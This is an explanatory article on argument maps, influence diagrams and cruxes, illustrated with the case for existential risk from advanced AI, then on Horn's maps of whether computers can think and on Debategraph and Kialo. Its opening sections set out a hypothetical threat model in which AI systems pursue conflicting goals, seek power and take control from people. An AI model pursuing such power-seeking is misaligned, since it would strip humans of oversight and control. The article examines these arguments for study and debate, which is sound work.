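# Argument maps and models of the debate over advanced AI risk

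## Argument maps, influence diagrams and the case for AI risk

An argument map is a diagram whose boxes hold claims or arguments and whose links show that one supports or disputes another. The claim at the top, which all the others connect to directly or through a chain, is the root claim. Reasoning Lab's *What is argument mapping?* explains that a line in an argument map means only that one thing is a reason to believe, or not to believe, another. Mind maps look similar, but their lines can mean almost any association.

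Argument mapping dates back to at least 1826, when Richard Whately, an archbishop who wrote a much-reprinted logic textbook, advised students to draw an argument out as a tree. Early in the twentieth century, the legal theorist John Henry Wigmore charted legal arguments with numbered premises. In 1950 the philosopher Monroe Beardsley introduced what became the standard scheme, numbered statements joined by arrows. By 2013 there were more than sixty computer programs for drawing such diagrams.

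Since the 1990s, several groups have used argument maps and related probabilistic models to set out the debate over machine intelligence. The early maps covered whether computers can think, while later ones cover whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. One short argument for AI risk, written in three ways, is enough to show how the tools differ.

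### The case as a numbered list

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Some of those systems will pursue goals that conflict with human goals.
3. Those systems will be able to take control from people.
4. Therefore AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe.

Each premise has supporting arguments. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, cite recent progress and the talent and money going into the field as grounds for expecting AI systems to keep improving until they are extremely powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews two common reasons to expect conflicting goals: it is difficult to specify precisely what people want an AI to do, and an AI is likely to adopt instrumental goals, which it values only as means to its final goal. As for control, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the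 basic AI x-risk case*, describes how superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, perhaps after an "intelligence explosion" in which it repeatedly improves itself, or might gradually accumulate power and resources because its greater intelligence makes them easier to get.

Writers divide the case for AI risk into different premises. Cappelen and colleagues use two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Grace assumes that superhuman AI will be built and divides the rest of the case into three questions: whether such systems will have goals, whether those goals will be bad, and whether bad goals will lead to a bad future. The premises in one list therefore rarely match those in another. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses a well-known argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and includes a table matching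 his premises to its own claims, with a warning that the two sets are closely related but not identical.

A list preserves exact wording and order, so a reader can check whether the conclusion follows. Here it does not quite follow, since a system that is able to take control might never do so. A bare list leaves out the reasons for its premises, but these can be added. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a wiki page by the research group AI Impacts, gives supporting reasons under each premise and seven counterarguments at the end. Only two of the seven are tagged with the sub-claim they attack, so the reader has to work out which sub-claims the other five attack.

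### The case as an argument map

A map shows those connections. The version below adds one support, one objection to a premise, and one undercut, which is an objection to the step from the premises to the conclusion.

```
ROOT CLAIM: AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe.
 |
 |-- PREMISES (taken together)
 |     |-- People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
 |     |-- Some of those systems will pursue goals that conflict with ours.
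 |     |     |-- SUPPORT: People cannot specify precisely what they want
 |     |     |            an AI to do.
 |     |     |-- OBJECTION: Systems trained on human examples may learn
 |     |                    goals close enough to ours.
 |     |-- Those systems will be able to take control.
 |
 |-- UNDERCUT (of the step from the premises to the root claim):
       A system may have such goals and such abilities and still not
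       take every opportunity to advance its goals.
```

Grace objects that image generators have learned what human faces look like and almost never produce blatantly malformed ones. If a system learned human values equally well, the remaining error might be harmless, so the question is how accurate the learning must be.

Suppose someone says that a wall is red because it looks red. The reply "I painted it white yesterday" disputes the conclusion, while "there is a red lamp shining on it" is an undercut, which removes the reason for believing the wall is red but leaves its colour open. The undercut in the map, also adapted from a point of Grace's, works the same way. A system that perfectly maximised some quantity would have reason to control anything that gave it leverage. But real systems, including people, only approximate this, and something can push toward an outcome in many circumstances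 without taking every opportunity to bring it about.

Proponents usually fill that gap with the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, including power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis and that its leading defences do not establish that version. This leaves the thesis unproved but does not refute it. Where an objection belongs on a map depends partly on how finely the mapper has divided the case. On the map above, Thorstad's argument would sit beneath the undercut and strengthen it. If the mapper added the thesis as a fourth premise, his argument would instead attack the link between the thesis and its defences.

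The map shows reasons beside the claims they bear on, and replies can be added to it. For example, *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* argues that values good enough under ordinary conditions can lead to terrible results once a powerful system optimises for them. This reply would go directly below Grace's objection.

An argument map does not produce a probability. One support and one objection under a premise do not cancel out, and five weak supports need not outweigh one strong objection. AI Impacts makes this point in its list of counterarguments to the case for AI risk, saying that whether the case succeeds is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one", because it depends on how far AI goals differ from ours, how much more capable the systems are and how easily they can cause destruction.

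### The case as an influence diagram

An influence diagram is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities bear on which. Decision analysts developed the form in the 1970s. Once a modeller supplies numbers, a computer can calculate the probability of any node. With made-up figures, the example becomes:

```
Far more         Conflicting       Able to take
capable AI  -->  goals        -->  control       -->  Catastrophe
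   0.8              0.3               0.5                0.12
```

Each figure is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.3 is the probability that some systems have conflicting goals *given* that people build far more capable systems, and the 0.5 is the probability that those systems can take control given both of the earlier steps. The calculation is

P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(conflict | capable) × P(control | capable, conflict) = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12,

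where the vertical bar means "given". This treats catastrophe as certain once all three steps have happened. A modeller who accepts the undercut would add a fourth factor, the chance that systems able to take control actually do. If that is 0.5 as well, the result falls to 0.06.

Forgetting the conditions changes the answer. Suppose that, once people have built far more capable systems, the chance of an intelligence explosion is 0.4. With an explosion, let the probability of conflicting goals be 0.45 and the probability that AI can take control be 0.8; without one, let them be 0.2 and 0.3. Averaged over the two possibilities, conflict has a probability of 0.3 and control 0.5, and multiplying those averages by 0.8 gives 0.12 again. But conflict and control now tend to occur together, because an explosion makes both likelier. If nothing else connects them, the correct figure is

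0.8 × (0.4 × 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.144.

An influence diagram handles this by giving the explosion its own node, with arrows to both of the others. People who estimate the steps one by one can easily miss this shared influence. Carlsmith (2022) assigned such probabilities to his own premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He warns that it is hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, so estimators may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, he notes, in which case extra premises push the final figure down. Three premises at 0.9 each give 0.73, while ten give 0.35, even if the longer list only describes the same story in more detail. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe, so at best it is a lower bound on the total.

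Cappelen and colleagues turn a list into a model of this sort. They ask how each of their two premises might fail and arrive at four "survival stories": science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that let people live, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first story fails, multiplied by the chance that each later story fails given that all the earlier ones have failed.

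Unlike an argument map, a model with numbers can be used to calculate and compare the effects of different actions. If a research programme would lower the chance of conflicting goals from 0.3 to 0.2, the result in the simple example would fall from 0.12 to 0.08, and a funder could weigh that reduction against the programme's cost.

However, the diagram omits the reasons behind its probabilities. The figure of 0.3 reflects both the difficulty of specifying goals and the analogy with faces, but two modellers could choose it for quite different reasons. Someone with a new reply to Grace cannot tell from the diagram whether the modeller has already allowed for it.

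A deeper difficulty is that people may disagree about which nodes belong in the diagram. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two polarised camps. One camp views AI as a controllable tool and considers doom unlikely, while the other views it as an uncontrollable agent and gives doom a high probability. Someone in the first camp could assign a tiny probability to "some systems will pursue goals that conflict with ours", but that would misstate the disagreement, because they don't think such systems should be described as having goals of their own. An argument map handles this slightly better because it can include "AI systems are tools" as a written objection, though still under a root claim that the other camp chose.

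### Cruxes

A question is a crux for someone if changing their answer to it would change their view of the main question. The term spread through the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. In *Double Crux*, part of the centre's handbook, Sabien gives the example of someone who favours school dress codes because they believe the codes reduce distraction and weaken social stratification among pupils. If good evidence showed that dress codes do neither, that person might well stop supporting them. Two people arguing about dress codes can then stop repeating their conclusions and look up whether the codes affect concentration, which researchers can study. A *double* crux is a claim that the two people disagree about and that could change either one's mind.

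The reply to Grace quoted earlier ends by suggesting that many of the gaps she sees may stem from whether people accept or reject an intelligence explosion, which would make that question a crux for AI risk. With the made-up numbers above, someone who became certain that an explosion would follow would raise their estimate from 0.144 to 0.288, while certainty that none would follow would lower it to 0.048. The question would hardly matter to someone who thinks slow accumulation of power is just as dangerous.

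Whether a claim is a crux therefore depends on the person considering it, and an argument map alone does not show which claims are cruxes. Sabien notes that people who argue to win have a motive to hide their real crux in a list of eleven supporting points, and a map would put all eleven in the same kind of box. An influence diagram can show which quantities affect the result most, but only for the person whose numbers it uses.

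### The hopes attached to mapping

In 1962 the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart imagined that a computer would automatically display an argument's structure once someone had entered the links between its steps. He complained that prose forces a structure with many branches into a single line. People in the AI debate later had more specific hopes for such tools.

A map might help people find replies they have overlooked. Grace says that others may already have filled the gaps in her list, in the many writings on the subject that she has not read. If the debate had a shared map, she could have looked under each premise for an answer, and everyone could have seen which objections still needed a reply.

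People also hoped that two readers who reached opposite conclusions could compare their views claim by claim and find the source of their disagreement. Carlsmith says he published numbers partly for this reason, because he thinks they make disagreement more productive than phrases such as "significant risk" do. Sabien hoped that searching for cruxes would at least lead people to agree on the same if-then statements, though he says the technique has had only preliminary success and has not been formally studied.

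AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) takes only a few minutes to read and might save newcomers a lot of other reading. It summarises each argument in a few sentences, with selected counterarguments and, for most arguments, the names of people who have discussed them favourably. AI Impacts cautions that the arguments often do not describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, so a reader should not count them as ten separate reasons for alarm.

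The best evidence that mapping does anyone good comes from classrooms. Alvarez's meta-analysis found that critical-thinking courses built on argument mapping raised students' scores on standard tests by about 0.70 standard deviations, roughly twice the gain from ordinary critical-thinking courses. Those students were learning to reason. Whether maps help experts who already know the arguments and still disagree is a separate matter, on which the attempts to map the AI debate bear more directly:

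- 1998: Robert Horn publishes a series of large maps of the debate on whether computers can think.
- From 2008: Debategraph, and later Kialo, let members of the public build maps of disputed questions online.
- 2019: a diagram connects the main hypotheses in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- 2021: the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project sets out to turn a diagram of that kind into a model with numbers.
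- 2022: Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI appears, one of several works that put probabilities on the steps to catastrophe.
- 2024: forecasting researchers report which questions would change forecasters' minds about AI risk.
- 2025: *Why They Disagree* (2025) presents chains of reasoning about AI risk that language models extracted from what people had said.

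## Horn's maps of the debate on whether computers can think

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*, Horn (1998) imagines Turing coming back to life that year to ask whether he had been right. Turing would have had to search almost 300 journals and books across philosophy, computer science, psychology and physics, and nobody had published a map of the whole argument.

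Robert Horn, a political scientist, was a visiting scholar at Stanford University when he set out to map the debate on whether computers can think. His collaborators, Jeffrey Yoshimi, Mark Deering and Russ McBride, all worked in philosophy. In 1998 the four published *Mapping Great Debates: Can Computers Think?*, a set of seven sheets, each three feet by four, with a handbook.

Yoshimi (2004), in *Mapping the Structure of Debate*, reports that the team read over 400 articles and books and extracted 801 arguments by more than 380 authors. They sorted these into 77 "regions", each devoted to a question such as whether computers can be creative or have free will. The number of authors differs in other accounts. It is almost 400 in Horn's paper, over 400 in the Bhaktivedanta Institute's *Can Computers Think?* (1999), a notice for a talk by Horn and McBride, and over 300 in Open to Persuasion's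 *Can computers think?* (2007), a blog post. Yoshimi's figures are the best ones to use because he worked on the maps and his numbers are the most exact. The work grew quickly towards the end. Horn, Yoshimi and Deering's progress report, *Using Argumentation Analysis to Examine History and Status of a Major Debate* (1997), described only six sheets and almost 600 claims.

A post on the LessWrong forum, *Visual maps of the historical arguments in the topic, "Can computers think?"*, lists the titles:

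1. Can computers think?
2. Can the Turing test determine whether computers can think?
3. Can physical symbol systems think? (These are machines that work by manipulating symbols according to rules.)
4. Can Chinese Rooms think?
5. Can connectionist networks think? Can computers think in images? (Connectionist networks are the ancestors of today's neural networks.)
6. Do computers have to be conscious to think?
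7. Are thinking computers mathematically possible?

These maps cover machine thought and do not address AI catastrophe. Settling Turing's question would leave most of the case for AI risk open. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion shortly before the maps came out, and its win did not depend on whether it was thinking. Similarly, a system that does not think, in whatever sense philosophers require, could still be able to take control from people. The two debates overlap mainly on the premise that people will build AI systems far more capable than themselves. If computers could never be creative, for example, that would limit how capable they could become.

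### Boxes and links

Each box on the maps briefly summarizes a whole argument, often with an illustration. Yoshimi points out that every box could be expanded into its own argument map, with separate premises and a conclusion.

A region begins with a focus box, which states the position in dispute, often without naming an author. The team needed these boxes because critics frequently attack a view that nobody has stated in print in quite that form. For example, many people have denied that machines can have free will, but it is hard to find the person they were answering. Yoshimi says that searching for such people took a lot of work and often turned up someone the critic did not have in mind.

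The maps use three kinds of link and a label:

- *Supported by* leads to something that upholds a claim, such as evidence, a thought experiment, a working program, or an extension or qualification of the claim.
- *Disputed by* leads to a charge against a claim. This may be a flat denial, a counterexample, a complaint about emphasis, or a warning about the dangers an argument might raise.
- *Interpreted as* leads to a version of a claim that one of the disputants has substantially reframed.
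- *Anticipated by* is a label inside a box. It marks an objection that an author raised against a position in order to answer it.

*Modelling Scholarly Debate* (Benn, 2009) describes another label, *as articulated by*, for one author's argument as restated by another. Critics often distort the arguments they restate, and the label let the mapmakers avoid attributing a critic's version to the original author.

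The arrows run from a claim to its reply, so a reader follows the debate in roughly the order it happened.

Horn deliberately made the links loose. He started from the work of the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, a warrant that connects the grounds to the claim, and backing for the warrant. Giving each of these its own box would have made the maps tangled, so the team sometimes put grounds, warrants and backing inside the claim box. Support and dispute then became what Horn calls "fuzzy categories", broad enough to cover the many ways scholars answer one another. With a stricter scheme, the team would have had to leave out many of those answers or invent a new kind of link for each.

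The links in Horn's maps don't show which part of an argument an objection attacks. Suppose someone argues that a wall is red because it looks red. The maps would use the same "disputed by" link for "I painted the wall white yesterday", which denies the conclusion, and for "there is a red lamp shining on it", which only denies that the wall's looking red is good evidence that it is red.

The support links are looser still. Yoshimi finds that they stand for three different relations. One argument may strengthen the conclusion of another, as most readers would expect. An argument may also "support" a later one just because the later author drew on it, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger in his attacks on AI. And a specific version of a view may "support" the general view. For example, the claim that consciousness arises from higher-order representations (roughly, mental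 states about other mental states) has four supports of this last kind, by Johnson-Laird, Dennett, Rosenthal and Pollack, which are versions of the same idea rather than four separate reasons to believe it.

### A thread through the Chinese Room

Map 4 covers the Chinese room, the best-known argument in the debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 to show conclusively that digital computers cannot understand language or think, now or in the future.

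Searle imagines himself in a closed room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him notes in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. The people outside find his answers as good as a native speaker's. He has carried out a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word, so he concludes that carrying out a program can never be enough for understanding.

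One line of the exchange that followed looks like this in a simplified version of the maps' notation:

```
Machines can or will be able to think. (Turing, 1950)
   |
   |  is disputed by
   v
THE CHINESE ROOM: A man can carry out a program for Chinese
and understand no Chinese. (Searle, 1980)
   |
   |  is disputed by
   v
THE SYSTEMS REPLY: The man is only a component. The man, the
rulebook and the notes together do understand.
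(anticipated by Searle, 1980)
   |
   |  is disputed by
   v
Let him memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head.
Now nothing is left outside him, and he still understands
no Chinese. (Searle, 1980)
   |
   |  is disputed by
   v
The memorised program might produce a second mind in the
same head, and that mind would understand.
(later defenders of the systems reply)
```

Each box contains an objection to something in the one before it, though rarely to its main conclusion. According to the systems reply, the man understands nothing, but that doesn't settle whether anything in the room understands. The objection in the last box is that even a man who had absorbed the whole system wouldn't know about everything going on in his own head. By this point nobody is arguing directly about whether machines can think. A reader who came across the last argument by itself in a journal might have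 no idea why it mattered, and the map supplies that context.

Three of the thread's five boxes come from one article, because Searle described the systems reply himself and then answered it. Yoshimi says that whole regions of the maps sometimes grew out of a single author's article in this way. The number of boxes in a region therefore does not reliably show how many people took part.

Nor does the last box win because nobody has answered it. Its place on the map means only that the exchange stops there.

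The "interpreted as" link is harder to illustrate, but Searle's paper is a likely example. Searle attacked a view he named "strong AI", which holds that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" (quoted in Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). Turing had proposed a test based on conversation and predicted how people would talk. Reading this as a thesis about what a mind consists of changes the question, and a separate link lets the mapmaker show where the change happened.

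### What the rules left out

Horn lists eleven rules for choosing the maps' arguments. Some kept the project to a manageable size. An argument had to bear on whether machines can think, so the team set aside much of the philosophy of mind. When several authors had made the same point, the team used the earliest or best-known version. They left out personal attacks, repetitive exchanges, nitpicking, and arguments made only loosely, in an aside or a footnote. They put many technical arguments into ordinary words and dropped only the most difficult ones.

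Other rules led the team to add a sample of older arguments and famous experiments, along with a few outrageous claims to make the maps livelier. Map 3 includes the claim that thermostats can have beliefs, which may or may not have been added for that last reason.

Two of Horn's rules changed the picture of the debate more than the others. The first excluded tentative arguments. Horn complains that academics often hedge so heavily that it is hard to tell what they are arguing, and he compares such claims to a road that "may exist", which a cartographer would rarely draw. Excluding them keeps the boxes on the maps clear, but it also makes the participants look more confident than they were in their publications. The second rule held authors to their published views, even if they had since changed their minds without saying so in print.

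The second admitted only published arguments, which could come from books, magazines, journals or white papers, including reputable electronic ones. Horn excluded Usenet newsgroups (the discussion boards of the early internet), electronic forums and e-mail because he considered them too ephemeral and thought the positions people took there were still developing. If an argument later appeared in an established medium, it could go on the map.

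There was a good case for this. In *Understanding the Chinese Room*, Rosenfelder recalls spending a lot of time arguing about Searle in the newsgroup comp.ai.philosophy, where "no one ever budged an inch". Reading all those posts would have added years of work and perhaps very few new arguments. Yoshimi gives a more theoretical reason. He distinguishes a debate's surface structure, the quick back-and-forth of live argument, from its deep structure, the network of distinct and relevant arguments left once the repetition is removed. The maps were meant to show the deep structure, and the team relied on editors and peer reviewers to have done much of the pruning already, though Yoshimi admits in a note that this is an ideal.

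The rule suited a debate among professional philosophers and scientists, who eventually publish their views, but it would have suited the AI-risk debate much less. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people argued about the dangers of advanced AI on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4, and later on blogs and then forums, above all LessWrong. Horn's rules would have allowed a book like Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and probably a long report like Carlsmith's, but probably not Grace's counterarguments or the reply to them, which were both posted online. Even *epistemic maps for ai debates or for other issues*, a request for tools to map this kind of debate, is a forum post.

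A map made under those rules would therefore have shown many published claims as unanswered when answers had been circulating for years. It would have misled readers who wanted to find out whether anyone had already replied to an objection. Horn allowed arguments to be added once they reached print, but this would have only partly solved the problem, because many forum writers have no career reason to publish in journals and some of their arguments never appear there.

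The rule against tentative arguments might have done as much damage. The case for AI risk concerns what could happen, and many of its best contributors hedge for good reason. Grace argues that the error left in an AI's learned values *might* be harmless, and Carlsmith attaches a probability to each of his premises. A mapmaker could restate such claims as definite statements about probability ("the probability of this is about one in ten"), but if he wrote only "the error is harmless" in a box, he would attribute to Grace a view she does not hold.

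Horn says that the maps take no side and that he hopes they do not reveal what the team thought. He concedes that they are "to some extent interpretive", since the team had to condense each argument, choose what to emphasise and decide where it belonged. The team stayed close to the original wording to limit the interpretation.

### Yoshimi's theory of debate

In his 2004 paper Yoshimi turned the team's working habits into a theory. He proposes that one argument disputes another when three conditions hold:

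1. The conclusion of the second argument negates some statement in the first.
2. The second argument is relevant to the first.
3. The author of the second argument intends it to dispute the first.

"Computers cannot think because they cannot be creative" meets all three as a reply to "computers can think".

The first condition lets a reply target a premise as well as a conclusion, which explains how the subject of a debate can move. A premise that nobody questioned in the first round may be the main target by the third. The condition fits undercuts less well. "There is a red lamp shining on it" contradicts an unstated assumption, that the wall's appearance is a good guide to its colour in this light. It doesn't contradict the premise "the wall looks red" or the conclusion "the wall is red". Yoshimi allows for unstated premises, so a map can include undercuts, but only if the mapmaker first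 writes the assumption into the argument.

Horn's test for the second condition is to turn the first argument into a question and check whether the second argument is an attempt to answer it. Suppose someone argues that computers can think if they pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. The question is then "Can computers that pass the Turing test think?" The reply that computers cannot be creative does not address that question, so it is irrelevant, even though both arguments are about machine thought.

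A mapmaker usually begins with the third condition, looking for authors who say they are answering somebody. That condition is not enough by itself, because people can be wrong about whether they have answered an argument. The team also mapped some "implied" disputes, where an author had plainly attacked an argument without mentioning whose it was.

Yoshimi treats the three conditions as strong evidence of a dispute, but not as a guarantee. He imagines a writer who argues by assuming a statement and deriving its opposite. The writer then comes across an older version of his own argument, fails to recognise it and publishes the new one as a rebuttal. All three conditions hold, even though the two arguments are the same.

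With dispute defined, the larger structures are easy to describe. A thread is a chain in which each argument disputes the one before. A debate is a tree of threads that all start from the same root argument. The following small tree takes the Chinese Room as its root and leaves out most of what people have said about it:

```
The Chinese Room argument
 |
 |-- Systems reply: the whole system understands.
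 |     |-- He could memorise the whole system.
 |     |     |-- A second mind might then exist in his head.
 |     |-- Adding paper to a man cannot create understanding.
 |
 |-- Robot reply: a program with cameras and limbs would understand.
 |     |-- Cameras only feed in more symbols.
 |
 |-- Other minds reply: we judge people by their behaviour too.
```

A maximal thread runs from the root all the way to an argument that nobody has disputed. There are four here, containing four, three, three and two arguments. Yoshimi's measures then give these values, set beside the ones he reports for his own first example:

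| Measure | What it counts | Chinese Room tree | Yoshimi's first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinality | all the arguments in the debate | 8 | 10 |
| Maximal threads | paths from the root to an undisputed argument | 4 | 5 |
| Length | arguments in the longest thread | 4 | 4 |
| Mean length | average over the maximal threads | 12 / 4 = 3 | 2.6 |
| Spread | arguments that dispute the root directly | 3 | 5 |
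| Proliferation | branch points: arguments, other than the root, with more than one dispute | 1 | 0 |

The mean thread length Yoshimi gives for his example does not fit his other figures. His five threads share only the root, so adding up their lengths counts the root five times and each of the other nine arguments once. The total is 5 + 9 = 14, and the mean is 14 / 5 = 2.8.

The systems reply is the only branch point in the small tree. Yoshimi regards branch points as signs of an important sub-debate, because they show where an argument provoked several responses. He treats spread as a rough measure of the root argument's influence. Spread does not measure how strong the objections are, since a dozen weak objections give an argument a spread of twelve, while a single devastating one gives it a spread of one.

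### Threads that drift and trees that spread

While working on the maps, Yoshimi noticed that most threads have fewer than five or six arguments. Arguments in conversation may go on for much longer, but people tend to leave the original point by the second or third round, which the team called thread drift. In the Chinese Room thread, someone might answer the suggestion of a second mind by saying that programs will never be creative. This reply fails Yoshimi's test because it doesn't address whether the memorised program could produce another mind. The team would still keep the argument, which could become the root of a new thread in the region on creativity.

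It is unclear how reliable this finding is, because Yoshimi reports it from experience and gives no count of threads by length. The threads may be short partly because the team's mapping rules removed repetitive rounds and irrelevant replies, and partly because each move can take a year or more to appear in a journal. It is still plausible that threads are short because each reply has to address a narrower question than the one before, which makes it harder to say something both new and relevant.

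Spread has no such limit in Yoshimi's experience. Debates in which more than ten or twenty arguments attack the root are "not unknown", he says, and they tend to keep people arguing for years. He suggests that people may eventually run out of new objections or come to agree. His example of high spread is the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints major articles with many responses. It published Searle's paper with twenty-seven commentaries. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses six replies to the Chinese Room under separate headings, so a map's spread would depend on how many responses the mapmaker counted as distinct.

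If debates are generally wide and shallow, a map needs far more room for side-by-side objections than for long chains, and paper is badly suited to that. The team divided the material into three levels. The whole set had Turing's claim at its root, each sheet had its own root claim, and within the sheets were 77 regions of 2 to 30 arguments, with an average of about ten. To fit everything on seven sheets, the team had to squeeze the threads together. Yoshimi says this largely hid the formal structure of the debate, though showing that structure was one of the main reasons for drawing a map. Readers could still follow the arrows inside a region but could no longer see at a glance which arguments had drawn many objections or where the long threads were.

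To keep the maps legible, the team also let each argument dispute only one other. An objection that applied to three arguments had to appear in three places, usually reworded each time. Yoshimi defends this by saying that an argument aimed at several targets usually turns out to be a slightly different argument against each. That may often be right, but the repetition makes it harder to see when a large part of one side's case rests on a single idea. As remedies, he suggested putting the maps on computers, where hypertext could carry the extra links, or printing an atlas with a small piece of the debate on each page.

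### How readers received the maps

Saygin (2001), in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, begins with a problem that gave the maps an obvious audience, the difficulty of finding comprehensive material on artificial intelligence. Few people can claim competence in the whole field, she writes, and articles on a single question may be scattered over decades and several disciplines. She pictures someone writing about the Turing test among a huge pile of papers, trying to work out "who-said-what-to-whom". She knew this literature well, as Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test*, had reviewed fifty years of argument about the test in ordinary prose a year earlier.

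The most enthusiastic response Horn reports came from a graduate student in the philosophy of mind, who told the team that the maps would have saved 500 hours in the first year of study. Most of that time had gone on reading one article after another without enough context to see how they fitted together. This is one person's guess, passed on by the maps' author. The student specifically wanted a way into the literature and did not mention settling the question. In an earlier progress report, Horn and colleagues said that professors and students who tried the unfinished maps found many advantages in them, but the team did not measure any. Classroom studies of argument mapping do not supply those measurements, because they test the effects of taking a course rather than of reading a finished map on a wall.

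Horn says that many students were frustrated that the maps did not judge the arguments, and that many scholars looked at the maps and asked, "So, what's the answer?" He thought readers should act as the jury, but the question was fair because the maps gave them so little to work with. A box that almost every specialist rejected looked the same as one that almost every specialist accepted, and the loose links did not show how badly an objection damaged its target. After studying 801 arguments, a reader would still have had to weigh them alone to find out where the debate stood. Horn's imaginary Turing, who had no time to read 300 journals and books, asked for both the history and the status of the argument, and the maps showed the history much better than the status.

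People who study or teach mapping still admire Horn's maps. Reasoning Lab's *Argument Mapping* calls them a "classic series". Researchers at the Open University in Britain used them as test material for software, and the university's *Work on Robert Horn's "Great Debate" Map* describes one effort to rebuild them in a tool called ClaiMapper. Benn entered the arguments of Map 1 into a database and had a program sort them into coherent groups. The program found thirteen and, to Benn's surprise, put the philosopher Hilary Putnam in two that opposed each other. Horn had not planned for this use, which depended on someone first reading and summarising all those arguments by hand. These projects show that the maps were valuable to researchers on argumentation, but not that philosophers or AI researchers used them to conduct the debate itself.

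In 1998 Horn said that the team was working on maps of several other major debates and had submitted proposals for more. By the following year he and McBride had started mapping consciousness studies with a University of Arizona grant. Horn's website offers the seven posters alongside large murals on climate change, radioactive waste and health care, but lists no second series of debate maps.

Open to Persuasion calls the maps a masterpiece but also explains why they were hard to repeat or extend. A small team had needed years of "Herculean" effort to make them. The debate continued after they were printed, and the sheets had no room for related questions. As a remedy, the post announced that its author had moved the maps, with Horn's blessing, to a website where anyone could add to them.

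## Public debate platforms and volunteer maps of AI risk

The website that incorporated Horn's maps ran on a tool called Debatemapper. In March 2008 it became Debategraph, founded by David Price and Peter Baldwin, a former Australian minister for higher education. Anyone could edit a Debategraph map, as on Wikipedia.

According to *The great debates* (Weinberger, 2008), a magazine column about the site, users could redraw a map around any one argument, switch to an outline, attach longer text to a short entry, rate entries and link distant parts of a map. The links meant that an objection to three arguments no longer had to appear in three places, as it did in Horn's sheets.

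The first person to comment on Open to Persuasion's announcement, a self-described "hardline Wittgensteinian", said that virtually all the boxes on the map struck him as confused. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein traced many philosophical problems to the misuse of words. The site replied that the confusion could be in the debate or in the map, and that open editing would let people correct both. But Horn's team tried to record what people had argued in print, and editors who repair the arguments themselves are no longer keeping that record.

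Debategraph later focused on public policy, and its users included the White House and the British Foreign Office. Weinberger thought the site was promising but doubted that laying out a debate would resolve it. He describes a couple at lunch arguing about whether Boston taxi drivers were right to object to compulsory electronic toll passes. Their arguments could have been mapped, but he thought they disagreed because one believed that the world is basically fair and the other that it is not. The split that Field found between experts who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent may be just as fundamental.

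### How a Kialo debate works

Errikos Pitsos launched Kialo, now the largest site for public argument maps, in August 2017. A debate there grows in five steps.

1. Someone writes a thesis, which is the root claim, and tags it by topic. Some debates have several theses, such as rival policies, and each of these grows its own tree, as *Who has the last word?* (2019) explains.
2. Other users add claims below the thesis, in a column of pros or a column of cons. A claim must be shorter than 500 characters and can link to sources.
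3. Each claim can collect pros and cons of its own. Every claim except the thesis replies to exactly one other, according to *GraphNLI* (2022), so the debate forms a tree.
4. Moderators check that a new claim is relevant and that nobody has already made the point, as *AI in the Gray* (2023) describes. They also correct grammar, judge how strongly a claim supports or opposes the one above it, and sometimes move it elsewhere, according to *Putting Context in Context* (2024).
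5. Readers vote on a claim's impact, meaning how much it strengthens or weakens the claim directly above it. Kialo puts the claims with the highest average first. Readers can also vote on the thesis.

Horn's team relied on journal editors to remove repetition and irrelevant material before an argument reached the map. On Kialo, moderators do this after an argument is posted, so people who would never publish in a journal can contribute. Kialo's length limit also encourages contributors to split a long argument into parts that others can reply to separately.

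*Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) illustrates the format with a small debate about torture:

```
THESIS: Physical torture of prisoners is an acceptable
        interrogation tool.
 |
 |-- PRO: S1
 |     |-- PRO: S2
 |     |-- CON: O1
 |
 |-- CON: O2
       |-- PRO: S3
```

Three of the five claims are pros, but only S1 and S2 favour the thesis, because S3 supports an objection to it. To find out which side a claim helps, a reader has to count the cons between it and the thesis, including the claim itself if it is a con. The claim helps the thesis if the count is even and hurts it if the count is odd.

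Several studies report that in the vast majority of Kialo debates, between 40% and 60% of claims support the claim above them. This suggests that contributors answer one another, but it does not show that the two sides of the main question are evenly matched, let alone that they deserve to be.

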